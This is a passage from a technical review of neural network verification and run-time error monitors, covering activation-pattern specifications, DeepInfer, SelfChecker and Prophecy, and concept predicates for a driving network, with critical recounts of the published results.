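| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

The experiments use two fully connected networks from the 2021 verification competition, one with four layers of 256 neurons and one with six. The paper does not state which network these counts refer to.

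At δ = 1.00, all but 13 zeros follow the pattern for zero, but so do 20 images of other digits. Lowering δ to 0.99 excludes 19 of those 20 images, but also about a fifth of the zeros. At 0.90, no images of other digits follow the pattern, but only one zero in nine does.

Coverage falls this fast because an image must match every listed neuron. In the follow-up paper *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that the 0.99 pattern for zero lists 751 of the four-layer network's 1,024 hidden neurons. If each of those neurons deviated from the pattern on an independently chosen random 1% of the zeros, only about one zero in 2,000 would match them all. Far more do, so many neurons must follow the pattern more consistently than δ requires, or the exceptions must be concentrated in the same few odd-looking zeros.

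### Three properties to check

A mined pattern is only a candidate. Geng and colleagues ask a verifier about three properties:

1. *Non-ambiguity.* No input follows the patterns of two classes.
2. *Pattern robustness.* Every input that follows the pattern for class i gets class i: for all x, if x follows Pᵢ, then F(x)ᵢ > F(x)ⱼ for every other class j.
3. *Robustness within a neighbourhood.* Every input that follows the pattern and also lies within a distance ε of a given image gets that image's class.

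The second property makes a pattern a specification. If it holds for the patterns of two classes, that pair also has the first property, non-ambiguity, because the network cannot give one input two classes. Checking non-ambiguity first is still useful because it is often obvious without a verifier, as with n₄ in the small example. The third property is a fallback for patterns that fail the second.

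At δ = 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any pair of digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns, so at most one of the ten patterns can satisfy the second property. At δ = 0.99, they proved non-ambiguity for all 45 pairs, some by inspection and the rest with the verifier Marabou.

### What the 84% refers to

The main result concerns the digit 1. Geng and colleagues started from one image of a 1 and asked Marabou whether any other digit could score at least as high as 1 nearby:

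| Allowed inputs | Digits ruled out | Counterexamples | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of the image | None | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Within 0.2, following the 1.00 pattern | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Within 0.2, following the 0.99 pattern | All nine | None | None |
| Any image following the 0.99 pattern | All nine | None | None |

The last row shows the second property, which was proved for every possible image. The proof is feasible because the pattern fixes the state of most neurons in advance, so the verifier has far fewer cases to check.

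This proved pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract describes this as "84% of the data on MNIST", but the percentage applies only to the digit 1, and the 959 images are just under a tenth of the full test set. The 0.99 patterns for the other nine digits cover between 71% and 82% of their test images, and the 2023 paper reports no proof over all images for any of them. The proved pattern still covers far more than neighbourhoods of training images, which cover 0%.

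Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern is, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The proof shows only that the network answers "1" whenever the pattern holds. The evidence that such images really are 1s is that all 959 test images that follow the pattern are labelled 1. By the same calculation as for the random tests of G, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of similar images with this pattern are 1s. This evidence does not cover images unlike those in MNIST. Some images that look like noise to a person probably also follow the pattern, and the network is guaranteed to classify those as 1 too.

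### Neighbourhoods and colour photographs

For the third property, Geng and colleagues used the seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition around which counterexamples were already known. Six were for the four-layer network and one was for the six-layer network. With the 0.99 pattern as an extra condition, Marabou proved the property for all seven images at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3.

The paper describes the pattern as making these inputs robust, which is misleading. The extra condition only excludes the counterexamples from the claim. The network and its counterexamples are unchanged, and an attacker can still use an image that breaks the pattern.

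CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Here the network was convolutional, with 2,568 ReLU neurons, and δ = 1.00 gave no pattern at all. The property was also weaker, because it ruled out only one wrong label, the next one in the dataset's numbering. Out of seven photographs, Marabou proved it for:

| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
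| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The abstract's claim of a bound ten times larger on CIFAR-10 refers to the bottom right cell, where the proof succeeds for three of seven photographs. The paper does not report how many test photographs follow these patterns. On MNIST the 0.90 patterns covered only 8% of the images, and coverage may well be lower on photographs, which vary more. If no input in the neighbourhood follows the pattern, the property holds trivially. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that the method can run on a convolutional network, but it is weak evidence that patterns specify classes of photographs.

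### Minimal patterns

A 0.99 pattern lists every neuron on which nearly all images agree, whether or not it is necessary for the proof. The 2024 paper gives three algorithms for finding a *minimal* pattern, which still guarantees the class but would no longer do so if any one of its neurons were left unconstrained.

*Coarsen* tries to free the listed neurons one by one, and is essentially the last step of the relaxation that Gopinath and colleagues used on ACAS Xu. One pass is enough because freeing other neurons only enlarges the region, so a neuron that was necessary when tested stays necessary. The procedure makes about one verifier call per listed neuron.

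*StochCoarsen* removes a random group of neurons from the pattern at once and keeps the shorter pattern if the proof succeeds. If a minimal pattern has s neurons and the algorithm keeps each listed neuron with probability e^(−1/s), all s remain with probability 1/e, so about one attempt in three succeeds. The paper proves that, when s is known, the number of proof attempts grows in proportion to s·log|N|, where |N| is the number of neurons. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the probability according to whether the last proof succeeded.

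*OptAdvPrune* runs the verifier only after choosing which neurons to keep. To choose them, it generates adversarial examples with standard attacks and compares their neuron states with the pattern. Suppose the pattern is (on, on, free, on) and an adversarial example produces (on, off, on, off). Only the second and fourth neurons exclude this example, so at least one of them must stay in the pattern, and the algorithm keeps both. It collects such neurons over all the examples and then runs the verifier on the resulting pattern. If the proof fails, it generates more examples.

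For the digit 1 on the four-layer network, the results were:

| Pattern | Neurons listed | Verifier calls | Test images of a 1 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |

The mined pattern covers 70% here but 84% in the 2023 paper, for the same digit and the same δ. Perhaps the earlier figure comes from the six-layer network, but neither paper explains the difference. Coarsen did about as well on digits 0 (480 neurons, 98.8% coverage) and 4 (506 neurons, 97.5% coverage). The appendix tables for the other seven digits mostly repeat the figures for 0, 1 and 4, presumably through a copying error, so only three digits have usable evidence.

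The method also worked on a network with four layers of 32 neurons that classifies breast tumours. For one of the two classes, Coarsen cut the pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised test coverage from 81% to 95%. Both versions of the paper also include a figure of a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, where a coarser pattern raises the proved share of the "weak left" region. That share rises from 26% to 32% in the 2024 version and from 21% to 54% in the published version, by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025).

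Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal regions for digits have up to a billion times the volume of the mined ones. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so widening the range of every pixel by only 2.7% multiplies the volume by a billion. Coverage of test images is therefore the more informative measure.

#### How minimal the patterns are

Every pattern in the table has a proof, but the evidence that the patterns are minimal is weaker. Showing that every neuron in a 559-neuron pattern is necessary requires a separate counterexample for each one, and 27 verifier calls cannot produce that many. Coarsen does test each neuron, but it keeps any neuron for which the verifier gives no answer within five minutes. Some of the 491 neurons in its pattern may therefore be unnecessary, and a faster verifier could produce a shorter pattern from the same network. At five minutes per call, one digit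 can take up to 62 hours.

More importantly, the 2024 paper does not report how many other digits follow the minimal patterns. A pattern that covers nearly all 1s may also cover nearly everything the network classifies as a 1, including its mistakes. Gopinath and colleagues gave the same warning about patterns close to the output. The stricter 0.99 patterns were interesting partly because so few other digits followed them. Without the same count for minimal patterns, it is hard to tell whether a coarser pattern describes the digit better or only restates the network's output.

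Verifiers can also only handle networks of limited size. For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected hidden layers, Geng and colleagues could not verify any pattern. They estimated patterns with OptAdvPrune instead, and these covered 23% to 41% of the test images in five classes. For every image they tested, they generated 100 adversarial examples with each of two attacks, and none followed the pattern of the image's class. This result has the grade "observed on examples". The attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to satisfy it.

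### When a pattern contradicts a label

The 2023 paper shows a test image that is labelled 7 in MNIST but looks like a 1, and the caption states that the verified pattern for 1 disagrees with the label. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, in which no image labelled as another digit follows the proved 0.99 pattern for 1. Eight such images follow the 1.00 pattern, and the appendix shows three of them, labelled 6, 7 and 9. But Marabou found counterexamples to the 1.00 pattern, so it is not a valid specification.

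The problem it illustrates is still real. At δ = 0.99, 24 test image matches were with the pattern for a digit other than the image's label. In each case, either the label or the pattern could be wrong.

The proof establishes only that the network classifies the image as a 1, which anyone can confirm by running the network, so it can't settle whether the label is correct. The pattern adds that the image turns the listed neurons on and off exactly as most training 1s do, so the network does not treat it as an unusual 1. This isn't independent evidence, because the pattern comes from the same network, but it is a good reason to check the label again. Checking 24 matches by eye takes a few minutes.

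Labels also affect the pattern itself. At δ = 1.00, a single mislabelled training image can leave a neuron unconstrained even if that neuron has the same state for all the real 1s. At δ = 0.99, with about 6,000 training images per digit, this would take about 60 mislabelled images. A mined pattern is therefore less sensitive to stray errors than a property built around one image, which is wrong if that image's label is wrong. But if the labellers had consistently read a certain style of 7 as a 1, the network would probably learn this systematic error, and the pattern would include it.

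Geng and colleagues argue that a person would find the labels of these images wrong, and that their patterns fit the classes once such noisy images are left out. They may be right about the images they print, but the argument is risky as a general method, because if every label that disagrees with the pattern counts as noise, no image can be evidence against the pattern.

A fairer test would have several people read the disputed images, mixed with ordinary ones, without seeing the label or the network's answer. If they read a 1, the label should change. If they read a 7, the pattern is a bad specification, even if its proof is valid, and needs further conditions. If they disagree with each other, the image should probably be excluded from every pattern. Even a unanimous reading shows only what the digit looks like. A bank that processes cheques needs the digit the customer meant to write,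 so whoever sets the system's requirements should decide which digit counts as correct.

### Writing a pattern as a VNN-LIB query

In 2023 Geng and colleagues passed their patterns to Marabou by adding constraints on individual neurons. VNN-LIB 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, gives such patterns a common notation. The small network from the ACAS Xu section, with first-layer neurons a and b, can serve as an example. After a line with the version number, the query for "if a is on and b is off, then class 1" is:

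```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "layer1")
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>  H[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= H[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The `declare-hidden` line gives the name H to two internal values, which the model file calls "layer1". The first two assertions are the pattern. The third is the *opposite* of the postcondition, because a verifier searches for an input that makes all the assertions true. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the verifier shows that none exists (the query is "unsatisfiable"), the property is proved. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding.

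A query for the 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 would need four hidden declarations, one for each layer, and 745 assertions about neurons. It would also need limits of 0 and 1 on each pixel and a final assertion that at least one of the nine other digits scores at least as high as the digit 1. Not every verifier will accept this query, because the standard makes support for hidden layers optional.

#### The function and its internal details

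Roy and colleagues state as a principle that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents "rather than the internal details of a particular model format". One practical reason is that engineers then don't have to rewrite their queries when they re-export a model or reorganise its file. Queries that use a hidden declaration may still need rewriting, because the declaration refers to an internal value by its name in the file.

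A changed name is harmless because the query no longer matches the model and the tool should report an error. A changed order is worse. Suppose an export tool swaps neurons a and b together with all their weights. The network still computes the same function, but the query now describes inputs for which b is on and a is off. The network assigns those inputs to class 2, so the verifier reports a counterexample to a property that held before the swap. Rescaling can also cause problems. Doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the function and the on/off states unchanged, but it invalidates numeric thresholds like those in the newer rules of Gopinath and colleagues.

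VNN-LIB 2.0 defines each hidden value as a function of the input, so declaring a hidden value works like declaring an extra output and creates no formal contradiction. But two networks with identical outputs can have different hidden values, so an activation pattern is a property of one particular model. If engineers retrain the network, the specification no longer applies.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a query refer to several networks, which suggests a way around this problem. Engineers could keep the old network to define the pattern and require the new one to output "1" whenever the old one's neurons match it. The specification would then stay fixed while the model changes. But the verifier would have to analyze both networks at once, and the pattern would fix neurons only in the old one, so the proof would probably be much harder.

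### Patterns in a transformer

The class patterns above rely on ReLU neurons, which have a natural boundary between on and off. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extend the idea to a transformer by learning a boundary for each neuron. For a class c and a threshold t, they compute

purity(t) = share of class c with a value of at least t + share of the other classes with a value below t.

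A neuron that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and a neuron that carries no information about the class has a purity of about 1. The method picks the best threshold for each neuron and keeps the neurons with the highest purity. It then records which combinations of true and false occur among the examples of the class, and a decision tree condenses them into a shorter set of rules, so a class can have several alternative patterns.

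They tested this on DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, trained to classify Twitter posts as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. They started from 15 neurons per class. Rules from the first layer classified 38.9% of the posts correctly, and rules from the sixth layer classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model. The sixth-layer rules are fairly compact, with 20 to 38 alternatives per class and four to six conditions in each.

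The paper reports that the rules and the network agree 90% to 93% of the time on four smaller tasks, but for the transformer it gives only accuracy. Nearly equal accuracy doesn't mean that the rules describe the transformer, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of posts could disagree on up to 38.8% of them. The best rules also come from the last layer, where a pattern is most likely to duplicate the model's prediction.

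None of these rules has a proof. DistilBERT has almost a thousand times as many parameters as the small vision transformers that the winning verifier still had difficulty verifying in 2026. A proof would also need a definition of "every input" for text. If that definition covered all possible values of the numbers that represent words, most of the region would not correspond to any sentence, as with the boxes around reworded sentences in the competition.

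## Inferred preconditions as warnings of wrong predictions in use

When a network is in use, nobody has the correct answers for new inputs. An inferred property could still help catch mistakes if the network tends to be wrong on inputs that violate it. A small program called a *run-time monitor* could check the property on every input and warn a person about violations. The monitor would have to predict whether the network's answer is right, which is harder than predicting what the answer will be, the test that the digit patterns passed.

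A verifier can't settle that question without the true labels, so the evidence for monitors is graded "observed on examples", even for a method that takes its central idea from program proofs.

### Weakest preconditions

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, present this method under the name DeepInfer. It builds on the *weakest precondition*, a concept that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced for ordinary programs. The weakest precondition of a program N for a postcondition δ, written wp(N, δ), holds for exactly those inputs that lead to a result satisfying δ. If the program computes y = 3x + 2 and δ is y ≤ 14, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 4. The condition x ≤ 1 also guarantees the result, but it excludes inputs unnecessarily. For a program with two steps, the calculation runs backwards:

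wp(N₁ then N₂, δ) = wp(N₁, wp(N₂, δ)).

DeepInfer treats the layers of a network as the steps. It starts from a condition on the output, which in the experiments is "at least 0.95", and works back to a condition on each input feature, such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

Take a last layer with two inputs and one output, y = σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid reaches 0.95 at t = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, so the weakest precondition is

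2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.944.

This condition is exact, but it links the two inputs, and DeepInfer needs a separate limit for each. It obtains them by least squares. The smallest pair of values with 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.944 is (1.178, −0.589), and DeepInfer's rules carry the "at least" over to both:

x₁ ≥ 1.178 and x₂ ≥ −0.589.

This step loses the guarantee. The input (1.2, 5) satisfies both limits, but the output is σ(−2.6) = 0.07. The input (3, −1) violates the second limit, but the output is σ(7) = 0.999. Because x₂ has a negative weight, it needed an upper limit that depends on x₁. Each earlier layer repeats the approximation on limits that are already wrong.

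The least-squares formula in the printed rules, (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse when a layer has more inputs than outputs, as this one does. The values above use the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute. The rules also wrongly subtract the bias after applying the inverse instead of before. For the neuron σ(2x + 1), the exact condition is x ≥ (2.944 − 1)/2 = 0.972, but the printed rule gives x ≥ 2.944/2 − 1 = 0.472.

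Calculating the exact precondition would be much harder, since the weakest precondition of a whole network is the preimage that PREMAP and similar tools approximate. It would also be of little use in a monitor, because it holds exactly when the output is at least 0.95, which anyone can check by running the network. It would amount to a one-sided threshold on the network's confidence, since an output of 0.02 is a confident "no diabetes" but violates the condition.

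### From violations to a verdict

A new input usually violates some of the limits, so DeepInfer compares its violations with those in the validation data. It counts how often the validation data violate each feature's limit and uses the average count per feature, V, as a threshold. For new data, L is the number of features with more violations than V, and M is the number of remaining features. If L is zero, DeepInfer labels the prediction correct. Otherwise, it labels the prediction correct if L < V < M, incorrect if M < V < L, and uncertain if all three are equal.

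This compares numbers of features with an average number of violations per feature, which are different quantities. On the test data of the first bank model, for example, 28 features had 18,814 violations, an average of 672. L and M can't exceed 28, so neither inequality could hold with a threshold around 672. The code presumably differs from the printed algorithm.

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that choose between two classes, and compared it with an earlier monitor, SelfChecker. For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates how the internal values of the training examples are distributed. For a new input, it finds the class whose examples the input most resembles in each layer, and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's answer in most of the selected layers.

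| Dataset | Features | Networks | Test inputs | DeepInfer, time | SelfChecker, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 4 | 153 | 0.66 s | 3.65 s |
| House prices | 10 | 4 | 292 | 0.88 s | 3.66 s |
| Bank customers | 28 | 12 | 2,116 | 3.46 s | 5.73 s |
| German credit | 22 | 9 | 200 | 2.00 s | 3.61 s |

The times are averages per network for the whole test set. DeepInfer's running time was on average 22% of the network's training time, a ratio that the abstract mistakenly gives as an average overhead of 0.22 seconds.

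For the more accurate networks, the paper reports that DeepInfer had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.52 for SelfChecker. The paper counts the network's *right* predictions as the positives, so recall is the share of right predictions that DeepInfer let through without a warning, not the share of errors it caught. The first diabetes network made 119 right predictions and 34 wrong ones. DeepInfer let through 118 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones. A monitor that never gave a warning would have had a recall of 100% and the same precision, 78%. According to another table in the paper, DeepInfer labelled 43 of these 153 predictions incorrect, but the counts above imply only two warnings.

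Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions. They calculated it across networks from all four datasets, so it mostly reflects the size of the test sets. The bank data have by far the most inputs and features, and therefore the most violations and errors. Among the bank networks, violations range from 7,370 to 27,241, while errors stay between 1,024 and 1,064.

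### The replication study

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of both monitors, then compared the monitors with Prophecy, which learns rules from neuron activations. Two of the four authors had developed Prophecy. The study used the same 29 networks and a larger one, with 2.9 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

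SelfChecker's results on the image network were replicated. It flagged 64% of the errors and 3% of the right predictions, close to the published figures. DeepInfer's results were only partly replicated. The numbers of predictions it labelled correct and incorrect matched for the diabetes and house-price networks, but not for the other two datasets. For the first bank network, Ahmed and colleagues had listed 1,072 right predictions out of 2,116, or 51%, but stated an accuracy of 81%. The rerun gave 1,713, which is 81%. Pinconschi and colleagues found that one of the scripts lacked a branch of the code and that others read precomputed values from a file. They abandoned their attempt to replicate the table of precision and recall, including the recall of 0.98, because the table's columns for right and wrong predictions appeared to be swapped, two networks had changed places between folders,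 and some scripts were missing.

To use DeepInfer on images, the team had to compute its limits at an inner layer instead of the input. SelfChecker needed a change to its density estimate before it could process tables. Prophecy ran on both types of data without modification.

#### How Prophecy votes

For this task, Prophecy learns two kinds of rules at each layer, which link neuron values to either right or wrong predictions. A new input satisfies exactly one rule per layer, and a majority vote across the layers labels the prediction "correct" or "incorrect". A tie gives "uncertain", which counts as a warning in the study. Ties occurred only in networks with an even number of layers, apart from the image network. For one bank network with two layers, Prophecy gave 291 "uncertain" verdicts and only 60 "incorrect" ones on 1,058 inputs.

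Searching through the rules for every input takes time. Gopinath and colleagues later stored the decision trees themselves, which cut the time per check by 70% on average.

#### A recount

The study ranks the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)),

which is 1 for perfect warnings, 0 for random ones and −1 for warnings that are always the wrong way round. Here a true positive (TP) is a wrong prediction that the monitor flags. On the tabular data, the average scores were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, and the study concludes that DeepInfer did best on average.

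The printed counts are inconsistent with this conclusion. True positives and false negatives should add up to the number of errors the network made. The first bank network made 202 errors, but DeepInfer's true positives and false negatives add up to 648. The four counts give 202 errors and 856 correct predictions only if the 597 "true positives" are false alarms and the 151 "false positives" are the errors that DeepInfer caught. The same two counts are swapped for both DeepInfer and Prophecy on all 30 networks.

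Undoing the mix-up changes the results for the image network considerably:

| Monitor | Errors flagged (of 1,955) | Right predictions flagged (of 8,045) | MCC printed | MCC recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer, modified | 76% | 49% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 10% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 73% | 19% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

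Across the 29 tabular networks, DeepInfer flagged 47% of the errors and 48% of the right predictions, so its warnings were no better than chance. Prophecy flagged 47% of the errors and 17% of the right predictions, but much of its success came from three poor networks that were right only about half the time. Without them, it flagged 30% of the errors and 14% of the right predictions, which is better than chance, but only slightly. SelfChecker's tabular scores can't be corrected in the same way. Its table is based on 538 errors for each of the twelve bank networks, although most of them made about 200.

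SelfChecker does better than Prophecy on images but uses far more time and memory. It took 32 minutes to analyse the training data and another 23 minutes to check 10,000 images, and its memory use peaked at about 40 gigabytes. Prophecy needed two minutes for the analysis, 26 seconds for the check and about a tenth of the memory.

### Why errors are harder to describe

A good network makes few errors, so a monitor has few examples of errors to learn from. The image network was highly accurate on its training data, and the rules Prophecy learned from those data caught only a tenth of the errors on new images. When Pinconschi and colleagues gave Prophecy a balanced set of right and wrong predictions to learn from, it caught almost three quarters of the errors, but false alarms rose from 1% to 19%.

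That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate in a more accurate network. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of its inputs and the monitor keeps the same detection and false alarm rates. Out of 10,000 predictions, it would flag 73 of the 100 errors and about 1,860 correct predictions, so only one warning in 26 would be justified.

Errors are also less alike than correct predictions. Correctly classified images of trucks tend to share wheels, metal and a boxy shape, and the network's neurons reflect this. The misclassified images include a truck half hidden by a tree, a plane photographed from an odd angle and an image with a wrong label. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, and each needs its own examples.

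The experiment with the vision-language model CLIP shows the same difference. When Gopinath and colleagues mined separate rules for cars and trucks, the best rule for correctly classified cars had a support of 114 training images and covered 52% of those cars in the test data. The best rule for misclassified cars had a support of five training images and covered 5% of them in the test data.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor whose conditions use words instead of neuron numbers. The method translates an image classifier's internal values into CLIP's and makes 324 comparisons for each image, such as whether "metallic" fits it better than "ears". The monitor gives a warning if the results are closer to a summary of wrong predictions than to a summary of right ones.

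The classifier was right on 96.7% of the 5,000 test images and made 163 errors. Hu and colleagues used three quarters of the errors to build the summaries and the rest, about 41, to test the monitor. Overall, the monitor caught 16% of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct predictions. The paper also reports rates for single classes, such as 80% of errors caught for trucks, but each is based on a handful of images. The reported share of errors caught is at least half in every class, which is inconsistent with the overall 16%. For horses and similar animals, the monitor caught half the errors but flagged 92% of the correct predictions. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of errors available for the summaries.

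The same method did better on images altered by an attack. With one common attack, it caught 68% of the altered images and flagged 21% of the clean ones. With another, it caught 74% and flagged 6%. Every test image had an altered copy, so examples were plentiful. The errors on altered images also more often shared a cause. Hu and colleagues traced 93% of the errors from the first attack to the layers that extract features from the image, compared with 42% of the ordinary errors they could analyse. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more examples and how much from the examples being more alike.

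### Comparison with a confidence threshold

A much simpler monitor uses only the network's output. Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest number serves as the network's confidence, and the monitor warns when this confidence falls below a threshold.

Ahmed and colleagues and Pinconschi and colleagues both leave this monitor out of their experiments because earlier work had found such confidence scores unreliable. Networks are often overconfident. For example, *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an image classifier with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. But a monitor can work even when confidence doesn't equal the true chance of being right, as long as errors have lower confidence than correct predictions. A network with a confidence of 99% or more when right and 95% to 98% when wrong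 would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 98.5% would still catch every error.

In *ShiftGuard*, confidence ranked the errors well. A measure based on the distance between internal values carried some information, but adding it to confidence made error detection worse. According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), methods that use internal values to recognise unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarises careful evaluations in which elaborate alternatives rarely beat simple confidence scores, and *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a similar result across many datasets and types of network.

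These findings don't concern DeepInfer, SelfChecker or Prophecy directly, but they make the lack of a comparison with a simple threshold a serious gap. SelfChecker detects 64% of errors with 3% false alarms, which may or may not be better than what a threshold would achieve on the same network with almost no computation.

Internal values could still help detect errors that the network makes with high confidence. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) calls the confidence threshold a strong baseline but names overconfidence as its limit. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports that an internal measure of how typical an input is for its predicted class adds information beyond the confidence score, though the gain shrinks as that score improves. A good test of an inferred rule would be to apply it only to predictions above, say, 99% confidence and see whether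 it still separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

### When the data change

All three monitors learn what is normal from data like the network's training data, and Pinconschi and colleagues expect them to work mainly on new inputs of the same kind. If the inputs change, the monitors can give false warnings or miss wrong predictions. For example, if a bank starts to serve older customers, more of them will violate a limit on age, although the network's predictions for them may be correct. Prophecy can miss wrong predictions because one of its rules always applies, so even an input unlike anything in the training data can get the verdict "correct".

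The right answers can also change while the inputs look the same. If interest rates rise, an applicant with the same income and savings may become more likely to default. The network then receives the same input and computes the same neuron values as for an earlier applicant it judged correctly, so no rule about them can detect the error. Softmax confidence cannot detect it either, and it can also rank errors less accurately when the inputs do change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a comparison on medical images from changed conditions in which no single score was always best.

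The replication study happens to show how DeepInfer behaves when the data changes. On the original test files, each of the nine German credit networks was right for 198 of 200 applicants. On the data that Pinconschi and colleagues prepared afresh, the same networks were right for only 67 of 100. The error rate rose from 1% to 33%, but the share of predictions that DeepInfer flagged barely changed, from 51% to 49%. Its threshold is probably the reason. DeepInfer sets it at the average number of violations in whatever validation data it receives, so it can flag about half the inputs whether errors are rare or common.

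## Naming internal features in driving and taxiing networks so that properties can use them

A run-time monitor can use a rule about neurons even if nobody knows what the neurons respond to, but an engineer needs to know this to compare the rule with a requirement. For example, a proof that a driving network never steers left while neuron 31 is above 2.4 doesn't help show that the network meets a requirement about right bends unless neuron 31's activation is related to bends.

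A *concept predicate* is a true-or-false test on a network's internal values that stands for something a person can name, such as "the road bends right" or "the runway has a centre line". Researchers have built these predicates by training a small classifier on labelled images, by mining rules for labelled features, and by taking the meaning of words from a model trained on captioned images. All of these predicates are formulas over neuron values, so a verifier can work with them. But a verifier can't check whether a formula is true for the right images, so people have to do that separately.

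### A classifier that recognises bends

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network that Audi developed as a standby for a car's main perception system. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should head for and the direction the car should face. One requirement is that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is easy to write as an inequality on the output, but "the road bends to the right", like "pedestrian", has no formula over pixels.

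The team therefore splits the network in two. The early layers, f, turn an image x into a fairly short list of neuron values n = f(x), and the late layers, g, turn n into the suggestion. The method then has four steps:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small extra network h, the *characterizer*, learns to answer 1 for right bends and 0 otherwise. It sees only n, and training continues until it makes no mistakes on the labelled images.
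3. A program records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in n over the training images. These ranges form a box S.
4. A verifier searches S for values that make h answer 1 and g return a forbidden suggestion.

If there are no such values, the verifier has proved that

for all n in S: if h(n) = 1, then g(n) is not a forbidden suggestion.

The statement doesn't mention pixels, but it applies to images because every image produces some n. The proof doesn't involve the early layers, which makes it feasible for a network that takes millions of pixels as input.

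This is an *assume-guarantee* argument. It guarantees the output if the neuron values lie in S, but it doesn't prove that they will for a new image. A monitor in the car therefore compares n with the recorded ranges for each image and gives a warning if a value falls outside them, because the proof then no longer applies.

The monitor would be unnecessary if S contained the values for every possible image. Passing the full range of every pixel through the early layers gives such a box, but it is much larger because it must also contain the values for images of pure noise. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over all pixel values always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture.

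A small example with two late-layer neurons, n₁ and n₂, shows how the parts work together. Let the steering angle in degrees, with left as positive, be g(n) = 20n₁ − 10n₂, and let h output 1, meaning "bends right", when n₂ ≥ n₁ + 0.2. In the training data, n₁ ranges from 0 to 0.6 and n₂ from 0 to 1, and these ranges define the box. Whenever h outputs 1, the angle is at most 20n₁ − 10(n₁ + 0.2) = 10n₁ − 2, which is no more than 4° in the box. If "far left" means more than 10°, the network never steers far left in the box when h outputs 1.

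The property fails without the box. At n = (1.5, 1.7), h still outputs 1 and the angle is 13°, but the monitor would give a warning because n₁ is above 0.6. A stricter property, that the network doesn't steer straight ahead in a right bend, fails even inside the box, since the angle is only 1° at n = (0.3, 0.5).

The Audi results had the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues proved, subject to the monitor, that the network doesn't suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it doesn't suggest going straight, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. The box could also be responsible, since it may contain combinations of values that no image produces. They found that simple ranges were often too coarse, so in some cases they also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons, which removes some of these combinations from S.

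The ranges also reflect where the images came from, which was one stretch of the German A9 motorway in various weather conditions and lanes. The monitor might warn constantly on a mountain road. The paper doesn't report how often the monitor warns, which matters because a guarantee that didn't apply to one in ten images would be of limited use to a driver.

### Bends that the classifier misses

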